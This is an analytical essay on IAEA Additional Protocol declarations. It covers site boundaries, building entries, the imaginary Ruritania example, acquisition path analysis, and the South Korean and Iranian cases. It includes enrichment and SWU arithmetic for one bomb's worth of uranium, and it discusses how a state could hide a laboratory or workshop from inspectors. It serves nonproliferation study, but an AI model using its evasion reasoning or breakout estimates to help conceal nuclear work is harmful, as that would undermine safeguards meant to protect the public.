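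Before the Protocol, states already gave the IAEA a plan of each site and described the buildings that held nuclear material, as part of the plant's design information. Rosenthal and colleagues reprint a 1996 outline in which the IAEA's staff explained that they now wanted information on the other buildings too. The staff's draft article would have required states to describe the contents of every building. The final text lets a state leave out the contents if the building's use makes them apparent. A state therefore doesn't have to list the equipment in a canteen, for example, but it also decides which contents count as apparent.

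### What goes into an entry

The guidelines suggest giving each building's number of floors and approximate floor area, or its dimensions, although the Protocol itself does not mention size. Size is one of the more useful details, because inspectors who walk through only 800 square metres of a laboratory declared at 1,000 have a reason to ask about the rest. Each entry also needs a name or number that matches the map, and a code if the building belongs to a safeguarded plant. For such a plant, the state can refer to the design information instead of repeating it, as long as that information is up to date.

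The map should show the exact boundary, all buildings and other structures, and any roads, railways and rivers, with a scale and the direction of north. The Agency would also like the coordinates of at least one point, so that analysts can match the map with satellite images. Temporary structures count as buildings. After the first year, the state reports only the buildings that have changed, but it must resend the whole entry for each one.

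States do not have to declare what a building used to be, so a government can truthfully describe a former plutonium laboratory as a building for storing furniture. The IAEA points out in its 2016 guidance that inspectors may take environmental samples at any building on a site, and that traces of past nuclear work may raise questions, so a state may prefer to declare the building's history voluntarily. This is good advice for an honest government, but a dishonest one can leave the history out without making a false statement. It could not do so if states had to declare past nuclear work.

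The United States collects more than the Protocol requires. The form in the US Department of Commerce's *Draft Handbook for Sites* (2008) has spaces for all earlier nuclear-related uses of a building and for the floor area of each storey, starting with the lowest basement. However, the form is only for sites with a plant that the IAEA has selected for safeguards from a list of eligible American facilities.

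### Who draws the boundary

Under Article 18.b, a site is the area that the state delimits in its design information for a facility, or in the corresponding information on a location outside facilities. The state has often sent this information years earlier, so the Agency can see if the boundary suddenly moves. The site must also include all installations "co-located" with the facility or location that provide or use essential services. These include hot cells for irradiated material that contains no nuclear material, installations for waste, and buildings associated with manufacturing declared under Annex I.

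The Protocol defines neither "co-located" nor "essential". The IAEA interprets essential services as those the site's nuclear activities need. An ordinary electrical substation or sewage works counts as part of the site only if it stands with the plant. But if the nuclear work depends on a training or computing centre just beyond the usual boundary, the state should include it. Under the staff's 1996 outline, the boundary should normally follow or run close to the outer security fence. The final definition omits this rule. That makes sense because a government can move a fence, but analysts lose a benchmark they could check from a satellite image.

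Who owns a building should make no difference to whether it counts as part of the site. The IAEA expects many sites to contain buildings with different owners. If ownership mattered, a government could exclude a building from the site by selling it to a friendly company, while the same people continued to work there. Including privately owned buildings makes the first declaration harder to prepare, because a ministry may have to get a description from an owner who has nothing to do with nuclear energy.

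Most sites are single pieces of land, but some consist of separate areas, either because the site has changed over the years or because a building that provides an essential service stands apart from the rest. The IAEA recommends that the state explain such a layout, as well as any oddly shaped boundary, such as one that seems to have been redrawn to leave out a building. A paragraph is enough, and the Agency can then check the explanation.

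Universities and former nuclear research centres are harder to declare. A university might have one small reactor among dozens of ordinary buildings, and a former nuclear centre might now rent most of its laboratories to biotechnology firms. The state should declare the buildings that are relevant to the nuclear work. It can describe the other buildings in an attachment or in another way agreed with the IAEA. The IAEA considers it important to know which of these other buildings once held nuclear material or housed nuclear work, even though they are not part of the site. This seems a fair compromise, because declaring a whole campus would involve many people for little benefit. The drawback is that inspectors' right to go anywhere on a site does not extend to the buildings left outside it.

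Some hospitals have radiotherapy machines shielded with depleted uranium, which is very dense. Depleted uranium is nuclear material, so a hospital with such a machine can count as a location outside facilities and need a site declaration, though the site can be as small as one room. The IAEA prefers the state to request an exemption from safeguards for the uranium, which is sensible because a radiotherapy ward is an unlikely place for an enrichment plant. A hospital that holds only exempted material has no site, but the state may still have to report the uranium.

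A plant that has stopped work and sent away its nuclear material still has a site under the Protocol until the state declares the plant decommissioned and the Agency agrees. In the 1996 outline, decommissioning meant removing or disabling the essential equipment so that nobody could use the plant to store or process nuclear material, but the owner did not have to clear the ground. The rule is valuable because an idle reprocessing plant still has its shielded cells and pipes, and restarting it may be much quicker than building another.

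The rules are easier for small locations outside facilities, which need a site declaration after they close only if they have hot cells or once did work related to conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing. A university that closes an ordinary store of uranium samples can therefore stop declaring it, but one that closes a hot cell must keep declaring it until the cell is no longer usable.

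### Ruritania's research centre

Ruritania, the IAEA's imaginary country, declares a nuclear research centre called AEC-NRC. The declaration has 26 entries: three nuclear plants, 19 other buildings and four security gates. The table groups the entries by use and totals their floor areas.

| Use | Entries | Floor area (square metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot enrichment plant, fuel fabrication plant and research reactor | 3 | Not given |
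| Hot cells, radiochemistry and radioisotope production | 3 | 4,350 |
| Waste treatment and research | 3 | 2,510 |
| Enrichment development centre (building RA-18) | 1 | 1,070 |
| Engineering, physics, life sciences and workshops | 4 | 4,660 |
| Offices, stores, heating, security, cafeteria and visitor centre | 8 | 5,720 |
| Security gates | 4 | Not given |

For the three nuclear plants, Ruritania refers the Agency to the design information. The cafeteria building is 1,100 square metres, slightly larger than the building where Ruritania makes its centrifuges.

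Most entries are a line or two long, and some leave obvious questions. Building RA-1, which contains hot cells for examining used fuel, has a declared total of 850 square metres, but its main floor of 500 and its basement of 250 add up to only 750. This is probably a mistake. The declared floor areas of RA-5, the radiochemistry building, and RA-3, the engineering building, leave out their basements. The omission at RA-5 is especially unhelpful because the basement is under a radiochemistry laboratory, and the American form would have prevented it. RA-10 has three floors and 1,500 square metres devoted to "physics and life sciences support", a description from which an analyst can learn very little about what is inside.

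RA-18, which houses the centrifuge workshop, is the most sensitive of the 19 buildings. The Advanced Project Agency, a government body, leases about a third of it (about 357 square metres) in the October 2001 declaration and half (about 535 square metres) in the May 2002 declaration.

Cross-references partly explain what the tenant does in RA-18. The entry for RA-18 refers to a research project that Ruritania's ten-year plan links to the Advanced Project Agency's work on enriching uranium with lasers. RA-18 thus appears to contain two different enrichment technologies. In May, Ruritania reports that the tenant's work "has been expanded". Its research update of the same date extends the second phase of the laser project to December 2003 so that the Advanced Project Agency can assess the commercially available lasers. This may explain the extra space, but the update gives an address in another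 town, so inspectors would want to know what was expanded in RA-18.

Ruritania did not have to mention the lease, because the Protocol requires a state to declare what each building is used for but not who occupies it. If it had declared only an enrichment development centre with a centrifuge workshop, the description would still have been accurate in May, and Ruritania could have reported no change. The example is therefore probably more informative than many real declarations.

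The map also shows an older boundary, taken from Ruritania's design information, that included three more buildings. They once housed research on mining and refining very low-grade uranium ore, with less than 50 grams of uranium per tonne. The work stopped when it became clear that recovery would cost more than the uranium was worth. Ruritania sold one building to a solid-state physics company and two to a bioengineering company, and left all three outside the new boundary. Both companies say their work is highly proprietary but are willing to meet the Agency.

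Ruritania's account of the buildings' history is helpful because that history would explain any traces of uranium that inspectors found. The account is weaker on whether the buildings still belong to the site, since under the IAEA's principle selling a building does not by itself remove it from the site. Ruritania should have explained that the buildings neither provide essential services to the centre nor use the centre's services. If the bioengineering company still gets its heating from the centre or sends its waste there, the case for leaving it out of the declaration is weaker. The companies are probably what they appear to be, but a front company would also describe its work as highly proprietary, so the Agency would do well to accept the offer of a meeting.

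### Places just outside the line

If the Agency thinks that a place outside a site might be functionally related to the work inside, it can ask the state who is there and what they do. Article 2.b.(ii) sets no maximum distance. The state must answer "in a timely fashion", and Ruritania takes 34 days to answer a request about three places:

| Place | Distance from the site | What Ruritania declares | Operator |
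|---|---|---|---|
| Single-storey building | 2.4 km | Makes precision, computer-controlled machine tools | Private company |
| Two warehouses on a railway siding | 2.4 km | Store heavy-duty rail transport casks | State railway |
| Two factory buildings | 7.8 km from the RBA power station | Make corrosion-resistant steel vessels for the chemical industry | Private company |

All three descriptions are plausible, but the places could also be useful to a secret programme. Precision machine tools can make centrifuge parts, and corrosion-resistant vessels can hold spent fuel dissolved in acid. It is also unclear whether the warehouses fall within the site boundary. Ruritania does not explain what the casks carry. If they carry spent fuel from the research reactor, storing them is arguably an essential service, but there is no rule on whether 2.4 kilometres is close enough to count as co-located.

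The answer alone does not change the site boundary. If the state accepts that a place belongs to the site, it can redraw the boundary in its next annual update.

Outside the site boundary, a state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information. Rosenthal and colleagues list this qualification as one effect of governments' constitutional concerns. But by their own account of the drafts, the IAEA's staff had already included the phrase in May 1996, two months before Committee 24 first met, so it was not a concession won there. Argentina and Egypt later proposed adding a reference to constitutional obligations, but the chairman left it out.

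Germany wanted national law to limit all the duties to provide information, not only those about neighbouring buildings, and Belgium suggested similar wording. The staff replied that a state could then pass laws that neutralised the Protocol. Egypt later asked for a paragraph in the preamble on constitutional obligations and national sovereignty, which five other states supported and 17 opposed. The committee agreed only to a line in the preamble about respecting the rights of individuals. A state therefore cannot cite its own laws to withhold the description of a building on a site, even if the building is private.

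The objection was stronger for private activities outside a site. In the parallel debate on private research, the committee accepted Germany's argument that existing rules, such as those on industrial safety, did not give governments enough power to obtain the information. Mexico complained that "every reasonable effort" was imprecise and might create loopholes. Britain and the chairman answered that the phrase meant a serious obligation.

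The phrase probably matters less than the need for a request, because Ruritania could hardly claim that it couldn't find out what its own railway keeps in a warehouse. The state must describe everything inside the site boundary without being asked, but outside it the Agency can ask only about places it has already noticed. A government with something to hide next to a reactor therefore has a good reason to draw the boundary tightly, which gives the Agency a good reason to compare each new boundary with the old one.

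### Whether the detail is worth the work

A large research centre may have several hundred buildings. If each first entry takes half an hour, describing 300 buildings takes 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of one person's time. Much of the information should already be in the centre's maintenance records, and later updates cover only changes. A power station has less to declare. Ruritania's RBA station needs 13 entries, and its first annual update is simply "No change".

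The official American estimates are also modest. The *Draft Handbook for Sites* puts the burden at 3,357 hours and $139,142 a year for about 129 respondents, or some 26 hours and $1,080 each. This covers all American reporting under the Protocol, not just buildings, and is four times the estimate in the 2011 edition. Even the higher figure is small for an organisation that runs a reactor. Other burdens are harder to measure. Private tenants may dislike appearing in a declaration that could lead to inspections of their premises, and a busy centre has to keep track of minor changes. For example, the American form has a box for removed buildings, which include even trailers that have moved elsewhere.

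A less demanding rule could exempt offices, stores, cafeterias and gatehouses. At AEC-NRC this would remove 12 of the 26 entries and save perhaps a day's work. It would also leave 5,720 square metres of floor space undescribed, and a government could avoid describing a secret laboratory by labelling it as one of the exempt types. Covering every building is worth the small extra effort.

The declaration is less useful against a hidden room. A satellite image can reveal a building left off the map, and a visit may expose a false description of a building's use. A government that wants to hide a laboratory would probably do best to put it in the basement of a building that it otherwise describes correctly. Requiring the area of every floor, as the American form does, would help more against this than requiring longer descriptions of each building's use.

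## How the declarations are compared, with a worked example

Most false entries would look plausible by themselves, so the IAEA compares each declaration with the others. Its guidelines show why this works, perhaps unintentionally, through sample declarations from an imaginary country called Ruritania. Ruritania's manufacturing declaration lists one maker of nuclear-grade graphite, Specialty Metals Co. Its export declarations report sending 34 and then 21 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite to a reactor supplier abroad, but name the producer as United Carbon, Inc., in a different town. United Carbon is missing from both the manufacturing declaration and its first update.

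Whoever wrote the example probably just forgot the firm. In a real country, an analyst would notice the mismatch only by comparing the two declarations. The explanation might also be harmless, for instance if United Carbon had stopped production earlier and was selling old stock. But the analyst would have to ask, because the country might have a second graphite plant of unknown capacity.

### Putting the entries together

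The IAEA has an evaluation group for every state with a safeguards agreement in force. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes the information these groups use. Most of it comes from the state and the Agency's inspections. The rest comes from open sources and third parties, which can include other governments. The group checks whether the information is consistent, and the Agency has to deal with every anomaly, question and inconsistency before it draws its yearly conclusion about the state.

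An analyst can start with the cross-references. Ruritania's entry for its centrifuge workshop refers to building RA-18, and its entry for the pilot enrichment plant on the same site refers to both. Ruritania says that the workshop made 20 centrifuges for this plant. Inspectors already visit the plant, so the analyst can check a simple balance:

centrifuges made = newly installed + spares + broken or scrapped

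If inspectors find only 12 new centrifuges, the operator should be able to show them eight spares or the remains of eight broken ones. A government could still make extra centrifuges and leave them out of the declared total, but it could not easily send declared ones elsewhere.

The next step is to compare what the country makes with what its nuclear programme needs. Ruritania produces heavy water, almost all of it for nuclear use, but its power reactor uses ordinary water, as do all those in its ten-year plan. From May to December 2001 the heavy water plant would have made about 94 tonnes at the declared rates, and Ruritania reported no heavy water exports. If neither the research reactor nor the stock for export accounts for most of the 94 tonnes, the Agency should worry about a secret reactor that runs on natural uranium.

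Analysts also use the IAEA's physical model to work out what else to expect. A country that makes centrifuge rotors needs special steel, aluminium or fibre, and eventually uranium hexafluoride. An item is a strong sign if it has hardly any other use. Weak signs, such as the purchase of a machine tool, mean little until an analyst can connect several of them in a plausible scenario.

Janssens and colleagues consider when a hidden centrifuge plant would be easiest to find. While builders are laying the foundations, satellite images show nothing specific to enrichment. Buying and installing equipment can leave many more traces, some long before the plant is ready. Once the plant is running, its power supply, heat or waste may reveal it, but some operations have no strong outward signs. The manufacturing declaration therefore applies at the right stage, because it covers equipment that a state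 has to make before it can enrich uranium.

At this stage, analysts can also check trade data for unusual prices or quantities. But customs categories are often too broad to separate a sensitive item from an ordinary one, and some countries publish no useful data. Janssens and colleagues also find it odd that the Protocol requires states to report exports of listed equipment routinely but to confirm imports only on request. Each evaluation covers one country, and that country's imports are usually more relevant than its exports.

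### Ranking the routes to a bomb

The Agency cannot investigate every oddity with equal effort, so it sets priorities with acquisition path analysis, a structured way of examining how a state could technically obtain material for a bomb. Analysts use what they know about the state's nuclear capabilities to map the plausible paths. They then assess the state's ability to complete each step and estimate how long the whole path would take. For each important step, the Agency sets a technical objective, such as detecting the secret conversion of uranium, and chooses inspections and other measures to meet it. The case study *Developing a State-Level Safeguards Approach* adds that the Agency sets performance targets for these measures.

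Ruritania has at least four paths worth examining.

| Path | What Ruritania already declares | What it would have to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Enrich natural uranium | Mines, a conversion company, a centrifuge workshop | Extra centrifuges, conversion of the uranium, an enrichment plant |
| Enrich reactor fuel further | A fuel plant, a power reactor, the same workshop | The missing fuel, its conversion, an enrichment plant |
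| Make plutonium in a secret reactor | Mines, heavy water, graphite, hot cells | The reactor and a reprocessing plant |
| Take plutonium from declared spent fuel | Two reactors, hot cells, research on reprocessing | The missing spent fuel and a reprocessing plant |

Small entries can change the assessment of a path. Ruritania gives notice that it will recover plutonium from a waste tank that contains 180 grams of it, only about 2% of a significant quantity. But the work suggests that Ruritania has people who can separate plutonium, so an analyst should shorten the time estimate for the two plutonium paths.

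The analysis covers nuclear material but not the construction of the weapon. The IAEA says it does not judge whether the state intends to follow any of the paths. This protects the Agency from accusations of bias, and it means that a friendly government with a large enrichment industry gets the same kind of analysis as a hostile one. But many advanced countries have short paths and no apparent interest in a bomb, so a short path is weak evidence of a weapons programme and mainly helps the Agency decide where to look.

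*Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* proposes a more mathematical method. It represents the state's capabilities as a network, ranks all plausible paths through it, and assesses the choices open to the state and the inspectors. A computer is less likely than a person to overlook an unusual path. But the ranking still depends on experts' judgements about how hard each step would be, and estimates of completion time are especially uncertain and easy to bias.

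### How much uranium and how many centrifuges one bomb needs

For the path through natural uranium, simple arithmetic gives a useful first estimate. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which at 90% enrichment means 27.8 kg of uranium. An enrichment plant divides its feed into this product and leftover uranium called tails. Suppose that the tails still contain 0.3% uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.711%, so the plant needs:

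feed = 27.8 kg × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = about 6,060 kg

The enrichment effort follows from the standard formula:

SWU = P × V(0.90) + T × V(0.003) − F × V(0.00711)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed. The function V gives the value of a kilogram of uranium at each level of enrichment, in units chosen so that the gain in total value equals the separative work. Putting in the numbers gives:

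SWU = 49 + 34,828 − 29,517 = 5,360

Ruritania's workshop can make 200 centrifuges a year. If each delivers 5 SWU a year, those 200 would provide 1,000 SWU a year and take 5.4 years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Five years' full output, or 1,000 centrifuges, would take about 13 months.

The table shows how much these results depend on the assumptions. The first row is the basic case, and every other row changes only what its first column describes.

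| Assumption | Uranium feed (tonnes) | SWU needed | Years with 200 centrifuges | Years with 1,000 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 SWU per centrifuge, 0.3% tails | 6.1 | 5,360 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.2% tails | 4.9 | 6,320 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.4% tails | 8.0 | 4,730 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 SWU per centrifuge | 6.1 | 5,360 | 27 | 5.4 |
| 40 SWU per centrifuge | 6.1 | 5,360 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Feed of 4% enriched reactor fuel, 0.7% tails | 0.75 | 1,380 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

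A government with plenty of uranium can save enrichment work by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails, but this makes only a modest difference. The performance of each centrifuge matters far more. Early designs deliver around 1 SWU a year and modern commercial ones 40 or more, but a manufacturing entry gives only the number of machines. The Agency can learn more from the pilot plant, where inspectors see how much uranium the same model enriches.

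Reactor fuel would be the fastest feed, because most of the enrichment work is already done. Ruritania would need only about 750 kg, roughly the uranium in two fuel assemblies of its power reactor. But this fuel is under full safeguards and inspectors count the assemblies, so they would probably notice the loss at their next visit.

#### What the mine figures can show

Nobody would notice if Ruritania's mine declaration left out 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium, because that is only 2.4% of a year's output and 0.6% of the national stockpile. A country whose only concentrate was a 6.1-tonne store would not have to declare it, since the limit for declaring stocks is 10 tonnes. The 51 tonnes that left Ruritania's stocks in late 2001 without appearing in the export figures would be enough for eight bombs.

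The mine declaration is more useful for detecting a secret reactor. A load of fuel for North Korea's plutonium-producing reactor contains about 50 tonnes of uranium, which would be 20% of Ruritania's yearly output. Making the fuel takes somewhat more concentrate than that. An analyst might well notice a loss that large, especially with figures for each mine. The declaration is also more useful in a country that mines very little, where 6 tonnes might be most of a year's production.

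#### What the rotor figures can show

Centrifuges are harder to come by than uranium in Ruritania, so the workshop's capacity tells the Agency more about how quickly a secret plant could grow. Suppose that the workshop secretly runs at full capacity and each centrifuge starts work as soon as it is finished. After t years, the plant has done:

½ × 200 × 5 × t² = 500 t² SWU

It reaches 5,360 SWU, enough for one bomb, after about 3.3 years, and enough for 2.3 bombs after five years. If 20 centrifuges a year really go to the pilot plant, the first bomb's worth takes about 3.5 years. These times are slightly too short, because a plant needs a minimum number of connected centrifuges before it can reach 90% enrichment.

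If the workshop could make only 20 centrifuges a year, the same calculation would give more than ten years. An analyst who saw only the declared production of 20 could therefore badly overestimate how much time the Agency had. This is a strong reason to make states declare capacity as well as production.

The estimate is an upper limit on the plant's growth only if Ruritania has declared its true capacity and has no second workshop, imported rotors or old stock. Even so, the Agency can use it to decide how often it needs to check. If a path takes three years or more, a yearly review gives inspectors several chances to notice something. If the same workshop supplied a plant that used stolen reactor fuel, producing the first bomb's worth would take only about 1.7 years.

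### From a question to a visit

When an analyst finds a mismatch, the Agency usually begins by asking the state about it. Under Article 2.c of the Protocol, the state must amplify or clarify its declarations on request. Such requests are routine, and states probably resolve many of them by correcting an address or supplying a missing form. The Protocol sets no deadline for the answer, but the Agency tells the state how urgent the request is.

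If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors may be able to visit. Articles 4 and 5 of the IAEA's model text give them different rights in different places:

| Place | When inspectors may go | May the state offer something else instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | Selectively, to check for undeclared material or activities | No |
| Declared mines, concentration plants and uranium stocks | Selectively, for the same purpose | No |
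| Declared workshops outside a nuclear site | Only to resolve a question or inconsistency | Yes, if it cannot provide access |
| Other places that the Agency names | Only to resolve a question or inconsistency, starting with environmental samples | Yes, if it cannot provide access |

If the Agency has a question or finds an inconsistency, it normally gives the state a chance to explain before asking for access. It can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The Agency must usually give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. For a place on a site that inspectors are already inspecting, two hours' notice can be enough, or less in exceptional cases.

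To find the right records, an honest operator needs to know the reasons for a visit, but a dishonest operator can use them to learn which entry attracted attention. With 24 hours' notice, that operator could remove a few rotors, though probably not a whole production line or every trace of uranium.

The rules treat similar workshops differently depending on where they are. Ruritania's centrifuge workshop is on the site of a nuclear research centre, so inspectors can go there without having a question to resolve. If the firm moved the same machines to an industrial estate in another town, inspectors would need a question before they could go, and the workshop would be further from the places they visit regularly. This gives a government that plans to cheat a reason to put the workshop away from nuclear sites.

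United Carbon would be harder still to inspect. At a declared workshop, inspectors may examine production and shipping records, the obvious evidence of how much graphite or how many rotors a firm has made. United Carbon's address appears only in the export declarations, and being listed there does not entitle inspectors to visit. The Agency could ask to take environmental samples at the site, but a graphite works normally has no uranium to detect. If the samples did not resolve the question, inspectors could look around and measure radiation, but they would need the state's agreement for other measures.

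Inspectors therefore have weaker rights at a workshop the state has left out than at one it has declared. If the Agency asked about United Carbon, the best outcome would be a corrected declaration, because the Agency could then ask to see the firm's records if doubts remained. It would make more sense to let inspectors examine records at any place they had good reason to think belonged in the manufacturing declaration.

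### Why the Agency may not check everything

Article 4 forbids the Agency from verifying the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Rosenthal and colleagues trace this to governments' experience with ordinary safeguards, where inspectors must reach a technical conclusion for each area in which a plant accounts for its material. Some states thought the Agency did this without enough regard for whether it was useful. They also feared frequent visits to private firms that nuclear regulators had never supervised, and doubted that their constitutions would let them guarantee access.

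Japan, Egypt, Brazil and others wanted to limit all the new visits to resolving questions and inconsistencies. Brazil wanted an inconsistency to be "significant" before it could justify a visit. Australia, Greece, Sweden, New Zealand and Denmark replied that inspectors also needed to confirm that a country's nuclear material, and its ability to produce such material, matched its declared programme. The American delegation wanted largely unrestricted access at nuclear sites, where Iraq had hidden some of its work. It also warned that the Agency would be "fighting the last war" if it could not deal with undeclared sites elsewhere.

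In October 1996 the chairman divided places by whether the state had declared nuclear material there. Inspectors could check the places with declared material without first having a question about them. Most governments could accept this because they already regulated those places, while most of the others belonged to private firms. The division was a good way to get an agreement, but it reflects what national regulators already covered more than the risk of proliferation. For example, a centrifuge workshop without any uranium is surely more worrying than a store of uranium for ceramic glazes.

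The ban on systematic checks probably hinders the Agency little. Its staff had already said they did not intend to check everything, and later pointed out that most of the information was too descriptive to check mechanically. An inspector can weigh a drum of uranium but has no comparable measurement for a "general description of a building". Visiting every hot cell and canteen would also take staff away from plants that handle plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

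Inspectors also cannot visit declared workshops at random, which is a more serious loss. Germany suggested random sampling for sites and places with nuclear material, but the United States objected that it contradicted selective access, and the committee did not adopt it. For workshops outside sites, the Agency can use neither random sampling nor selective access. If it could visit one in twenty at random each year, a given workshop would have about a 40% chance of at least one visit over ten years. Under the present rules, a firm whose false entry is consistent with the Agency's other information may never see an inspector.

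The negotiators did leave the IAEA some freedom. They did not define "question" or "inconsistency", and they let the IAEA's staff decide whether one exists. They also rejected the word "significant", which Brazil had proposed, so a state cannot refuse a visit by arguing that the inconsistency is too small. Because a question can concern the completeness of a declaration as well as its correctness, inspectors can ask about a workshop missing from the declaration.

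### If the state simply leaves the workshop out

The obvious objection is that a government building a bomb would not declare the workshop it used. It would set up a second one under a false name, and the Agency would only be comparing accurate entries about everything else. The better the state kept its declared and secret work apart, the fewer mismatches the Agency would find. The estimate of how fast a secret plant could grow would also be wrong, because it would be based only on the declared workshop's capacity.

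This is a strong objection to relying on declarations alone. If a hidden workshop buys its materials domestically, employs people who stay silent and looks like an ordinary factory, the Agency may have no evidence that contradicts the declaration.

But a government that leaves out a workshop gives a false account of its industry, which it must update or confirm every year. Suppose Ruritania hides a second centrifuge workshop, and the Agency learns that a Ruritanian firm has bought enough special steel for 500 rotors, while the declared workshop made 20. The government has to explain what happened to the rest of the steel, and each explanation gives inspectors something more to check, such as another customer, a warehouse or a cancelled order. Without the manufacturing declaration, the steel might have been for a centrifuge programme that Ruritania had no duty to mention.

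A defector who described a factory for centrifuge parts in Iraq in 1990 would not have proved a violation. In a state with a full Protocol, the same report would describe a breach if the state had not declared the factory, even if nobody had yet brought uranium into the building. Other governments could then act earlier, perhaps years before the first centrifuge was running.

Honest entries also help, because they account for innocent purchases. If a country declares three firms that use high-strength aluminium for nuclear work, analysts can set those firms' purchases aside and concentrate on the rest. This works best for materials with few other uses. For common machine tools, the rest would include purchases by much of the country's engineering industry.

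The reply to the objection therefore depends on the IAEA having other evidence. The reply is most convincing for a country that has to import materials or equipment, and least convincing for one that can make everything itself. The IAEA acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance.

Nobody appears to have published a proper test of how often this kind of evaluation detects concealment. One could give analysts files on several imaginary countries, hide a weapons programme in some of them, and count the missed programmes and false alarms. Researchers have proposed ways to estimate the probability that inspectors would miss a step on a path, but such estimates depend mostly on the assumptions behind them. The real evaluations are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

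Real cases are a poor substitute, because the record leaves out any programme that the Agency has missed. They can still show that outside evidence sometimes exposes an omission. The IAEA used its access rights under the Protocol in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had not declared, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. The Agency did not find Turquzabad by comparing declarations alone, since Israel's prime minister had publicly named it in 2018, months before inspectors took samples there.

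## What happened when South Korea declared and Iran stopped

On 23 August 2004, when South Korea submitted its first declaration under the Protocol, it also told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium. According to the IAEA's report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), a team at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) in Daejeon had vaporised uranium metal in early 2000 and used lasers to separate out the uranium-235. The team produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium from 3.5 kg of natural uranium. Enrichment averaged 10.2% and reached as high as 77%.

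The product contained only about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. But 77% enrichment is not far below weapons grade. South Korea's basic safeguards agreement, in force since 1975, had also required it to report the uranium, however little.

### Where the uranium came from

Inspectors arrived a week later and made two more trips by early November. They interviewed scientists, took samples, and sealed the main parts of the laser equipment, which KAERI had dismantled. They also visited firms that had made laser components. They learned the most by asking where the uranium metal had come from.

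South Korea said the uranium came from a chemical plant in Ulsan that had processed imported phosphate ore. The plant had recovered about 2,500 kg of a uranium salt and 100 kg of U3O8. In the 1980s, two laboratories made about 154 kg of natural uranium metal, and KAERI later used a little of it in the laser enrichment experiments. Inspectors found 133 kg of the metal, and the experiments accounted for 3.5 kg of the 21 kg difference. The Agency was still studying the rather high losses that South Korea reported in purifying the uranium and turning it into metal.

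South Korea's records matched its account. But South Korea had dismantled the equipment in Ulsan, and had dismantled the laboratories in 1994, so the Agency could not confirm how much uranium either had produced.

South Korea's account of a second, smaller source was less convincing. It said that KAERI had made yellowcake containing about 25 kg of uranium from ore in a former coal mine at Goesan. But samples showed depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment and does not come from mines. South Korea sent more information on 8 November, three days before the date of the Agency's report.

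The August declaration was also incomplete. It left out some of the conversion work, which the Agency discovered only through its visits. It described three enrichment experiments, all from early 2000, but the Agency concluded there had been at least ten related laser experiments since 1993.

### How far the Protocol caused the disclosure

The inspectors learned of four kinds of undeclared work in 2004, and the Protocol did not play the same part in each case.

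| Work | When it took place | What exposed it | When South Korea acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser experiments with uranium | 1993 to 2000 | Preparation of the first declaration | 23 August 2004 |
| Conversion to uranium metal | 1980s | Partly visits to trace the uranium | August to November 2004 |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | Particles in samples from a research reactor's hot cells | 31 March 2004 |
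| Chemical enrichment | 1979 to 1981 | Open sources | 21 October 2004 |

The Agency asked to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, before the Protocol applied, and South Korea refused both times. In March 2004, a month after the Protocol entered into force, South Korea let inspectors in but did not allow environmental samples until it had submitted its first declaration. It still said that the laser programme used no nuclear material. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, KAERI told its ministry about the experiments only in late June, apparently because it had thought the amount was small enough to conceal.

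This timing suggests that the Protocol led South Korea to disclose the laser work. Once South Korea had submitted its declaration, inspectors could take samples at the laser centre, and they might well have found traces of enriched uranium. The Agency was already suspicious and might have exposed the work eventually, but South Korea had refused two visits without serious consequences.

Preparing the declaration probably mattered more than the questions in it. KAERI had dismantled the equipment, and states need not declare a building's past use, so South Korea could have sent an accurate declaration that left out the experiments, although this would have continued the breach of its basic agreement.

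The rules on uranium stocks would not have exposed the work either. The products recovered at Ulsan weighed 2.6 tonnes in total, well below the 10-tonne limit. South Korea probably had to declare the recovery plant, but could have listed it as permanently closed.

The Protocol contributed much less to the discovery of the plutonium experiment. Inspectors found two suspicious particles in samples from the hot cells in November 1997, when such sampling was still fairly new. South Korea admitted nothing when the Agency raised the matter in 1999. A second set of results confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea acknowledged the experiment the following March. The Protocol had been in force for six weeks by then and may have added some pressure.

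The Board ended its consideration of the case in November 2004 without reporting South Korea to the UN Security Council. According to the IAEA (2004), the Director General had called the failures a matter of serious concern but had found no sign that the experiments had continued. This leniency was probably sensible, because severe punishment would have made other governments less likely to disclose past undeclared nuclear work of their own.

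### Iran's declarations and the 2015 deal

Iran has applied the Protocol twice without ratifying it. It signed on 18 December 2003 and applied the Protocol provisionally until February 2006, according to the IAEA's report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026). On the Protocol's normal timetable, Iran's first declaration was due in June 2004 and its first annual update in May 2005, so the Agency could expect only two sets of declarations about rotor workshops, mines and concentration plants before Iran stopped. For nearly ten years after that, Iran did not declare where it made rotors or how many it could make.

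Iran began applying the Protocol again in January 2016 under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear deal it reached in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The deal also set much stricter rules for centrifuge components and uranium concentrate.

| Subject | Under the Protocol alone | Added by the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor tubes | Each workshop's address and scale of operations, once a year | A full inventory, reports of changes, and inspectors who could count and number every tube |
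| Bellows | Nothing | The same rules as for rotor tubes |
| Machines that make tubes and bellows | Nothing | Their locations, with continuous monitoring that included cameras |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Capacity of each mine and plant, national output and larger stocks, once a year | Monitoring to ensure that all of it went to a declared conversion plant |

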